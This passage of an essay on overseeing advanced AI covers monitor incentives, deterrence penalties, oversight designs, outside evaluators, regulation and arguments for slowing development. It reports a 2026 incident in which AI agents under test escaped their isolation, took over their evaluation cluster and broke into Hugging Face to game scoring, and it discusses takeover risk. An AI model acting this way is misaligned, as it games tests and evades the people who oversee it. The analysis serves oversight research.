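| Approve the robot or impose a fixed 5 mm cut | 0 | 9.0 |
| Set limits on depth | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Set the robot's rewards | 1.0 | 1.0 |

More power lets the monitor correct a biased robot, but also lets it impose its own bias on a good one. Approval alone is best if the chance of a biased robot is below about 9%, limits are best from there to about 12%, and control of rewards is best above that. Approval can also fail because the monitor shares some of the robot's bias. Here it approves the biased robot, even though the hospital would lose less with the fixed cut (8.3) than with that robot (9.0).

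Bergemann and colleagues prove that a carefully designed menu of rewards can remove the monitor's influence, as long as the hospital knows a limit on its bias. If the monitor misreports the robot's bias, the rewards lead the robot to choose an extreme act that the monitor would strongly dislike. With a bias of up to 1 mm, that act would be a cut of about 16 mm, when no patient needs more than 10 mm. An honest monitor that reads the robot's bias correctly never triggers this cut, but if it underestimated the bias by half a millimetre, the robot would make the cut in 5% of operations. The result also assumes that the monitor reads the agent's goals perfectly, and the evidence on chains of thought gives little reason to expect that.

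### The deterrence sum

Saunders's proposal to make up for rare detection with large penalties relies on a calculation that Gary Becker made standard in economics with *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the violator if nobody detects it, and the overseer detects 2% of violations. With a penalty of *F*, the violator expects

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × *F*,

which is zero when *F* is 49. The penalty must therefore be at least 49 times the gain.

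This fails if no penalty can be that large. A company can't lose more than it has, and people can do little more to an AI agent than retrain it or shut it down. If the heaviest possible penalty is 10, the overseer must catch at least 1 violation in 11. Penalties also come after the act, so they don't help a patient the robot has already killed. And the calculation assumes that violators respond to the penalty, but an agent may not if it expects to be beyond anyone's reach by then.

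The detection rate is also hard to know. An overseer who has caught four violations can't tell whether there were four or two hundred. If she thinks she catches 2% but really catches 0.5%, a penalty of 49 leaves the violator with an expected gain of 0.75. She can get a better estimate by planting violations and counting how many her monitors find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March 2026. But such exercises measure only how well monitors catch the tricks that testers think of.

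### What each design requires the overseer to know

Other designs reduce what any one overseer has to know, or make somebody else supply it.

| Design | What the overseer has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent overseers | Only part of the picture each | They may share blind spots or collude |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Which kinds of act could do serious harm | Permitted acts can add up to a harmful one |
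| Approval before irreversible acts | Which acts are irreversible, and whether this one is acceptable | Busy people approve without understanding |
| Safety case from the developer | Whether the developer's argument holds up | The developer chooses the evidence |
| Outside audit | What standard to check against | Nobody has agreed on a standard |
| Evaluators inside the company | Where to look | The company controls access and part of what they publish |

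Several overseers can pool what they know, but if three committees all read the same briefing from the developer, they have only one source, and each may assume that another has checked it. Mistakes also tend to be correlated across AI overseers.

Limiting what an AI can do requires much less knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. An agent needs all three, so an overseer who can rule out opportunity doesn't have to determine motive, which is the hardest to establish. However, a limit on each action can still allow harm through repetition. For example, a robot restricted to small cuts could make a hundred of them in the same place.

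Approval suits irreversible acts, because penalties and later corrections come too late to help. But an overseer who spends a minute on each of 400 daily requests works for six hours and forty minutes and understands very little. If she reviews only the 2% that are irreversible, she can spend 50 minutes on each in the same time. Somebody still has to sort the requests correctly, and a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one. For example, a hospital can delete a copied patient file, but it can't recall the copy once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

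A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system is not approved if nobody knows whether it is safe. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. But preparing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

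Something similar can happen with AI. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The reviewers didn't need to know more about the model than Anthropic did to find these faults. But noticing a gap in an argument is much easier than noticing that it leaves out an important fact.

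Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Accountants can check a company's books because they agree on what the books should contain, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra worries that plans to audit safety assume a science that doesn't yet exist, and wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop that science.

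### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

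OpenAI could in principle have known first, because it ran the agents. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take a person about 580 hours. Hugging Face knew nothing about the test or the agents' reasoning, but it could see that someone had broken in.

The case is a good argument for having overseers with access to different information. The victim could know about the break-in without understanding the agents, and OpenAI had the records that could explain it. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, then investigated. METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. No one could have learned that from either the break-in or a list of test results.

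It also shows how the other designs can fail. OpenAI had limited what the agents could reach, but the agents got past the limits. Requiring approval before irreversible acts protects people only if the agent can't bypass it. According to Christiano's November lectures, the agents took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. An overseer therefore needs at least one copy of the records somewhere the agents can't reach.

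Luck may have helped, because breaking into a company tends to leave traces that the company has reason to look for, but sabotaged research or a slightly misleading safety report has no obvious victim to raise the alarm.

### What companies have set up

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The same month, they and other leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public.

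Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. Tirole's problem arises here too, because Accenture would lose other work if the relationship went badly, so its judgement could suffer even without a bribe.

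METR has fewer ties of this kind. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company has started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Its stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted content.

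These terms are a real improvement. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped publication, though it made no redactions. But other evaluators still have less freedom than METR, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish.

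Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them with the teams of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes what such a team would have to investigate: how a company's own agents have misbehaved, whether training is hiding evidence of worse misbehavior, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors.

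### What outsiders have found so far

METR addressed the last of these topics in November. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI had caused much of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

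Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work behind these findings was separate from the new embedded team scheme and began well before it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The work is still the best available example of what outsiders can learn with extensive access.

It is also an example of knowledge that the public cannot verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have increased the risk. He may be right, but the public then has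 to trust METR instead of Anthropic. There is reason to think this is an improvement, since METR is independent and was not paid.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can therefore agree with a developer's overall verdict but question whether it has missed a warning sign. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks brought roughly as much change as 32 weeks would have a year earlier.

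### Laws and the people who must do the overseeing

Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. For instance, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Laws are harder to abandon, but neither laws nor voluntary commitments can supply the knowledge that overseers lack.

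The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those that help to select job applicants, though the duty won't apply before December 2027. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules are sensible for systems that a trained person can understand, but they don't set out how to oversee a system that nobody can understand.

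California's bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would register people who audit AI systems and give the public a way to report their misconduct. This could make it easier to tell a reputable auditor from a charlatan. But registration is only as informative as the standards behind it, and Cotra argues that there are no standards for judging loss of control.

All of these arrangements depend on competent people, and relying on AI may make them less competent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the tool, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were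 experienced, and the comparison covered only three months on each side. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people learn less when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code, so the loss isn't inevitable.

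Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, as airlines have pilots fly by hand. This takes time, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip it. The loss of skill is also easy to overlook, since a reviewer who has become worse at finding errors will report fewer of them.

### Whether development should slow down

If overseers are falling behind, developers could wait for them to catch up. Christiano argued for this in three public lectures in November 2026. He thinks that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%, though he says nobody has a model that could justify a particular number. In an interview about the lectures, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow.

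He believes people's ways of assessing risk are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong, or to respond properly. He also thinks stopping later will be harder than slowing now. A company that discovers its newest model is dangerous can decide not to release it, but the model still exists and somebody could steal it, which would put the company in a race with the thief. Slowing down earlier would give developers time to improve their security, governance and risk management before they have a model that dangerous to guard.

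Christiano treats the Hugging Face incident as a warning because it unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles. Mowshowitz largely agrees with him, but points out that such an incident could end well in several ways. An agent might stop once it had secured its reward, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

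The opposing view is that oversight can improve quickly enough. According to NDTV, AI companies present external evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. McCandlish argues that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access, and METR's access has grown quickly. METR considered the risk from Anthropic's July models low, and according to McCandlish, it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents, which suggests that warnings can change what developers do.

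The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace. They differ mainly over how much slowing is necessary and whether better oversight could replace it. That depends on whether oversight can speed up along with AI.

AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but designing a good safety evaluation takes judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.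 If capabilities speed up and evaluation doesn't, even a good institution will fall further behind. Better judgement in future models could reverse this, but it would also remove an obstacle to fully automated AI research.

The case for slowing down therefore holds even if Christiano's probabilities are wrong, because oversight currently improves more slowly than the systems it covers and some mistakes would be permanent. But a slowdown is useful only if people spend the time improving oversight, and the slowdown itself needs overseers. Inspectors could probably tell whether a company was running an enormous training project, because it takes so many chips and so much electricity. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano as wanting a pause in algorithmic progress, which is the development of better ways to build and train AI. That pause would be much harder to inspect, because a small team can have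 an important idea and keep it secret.
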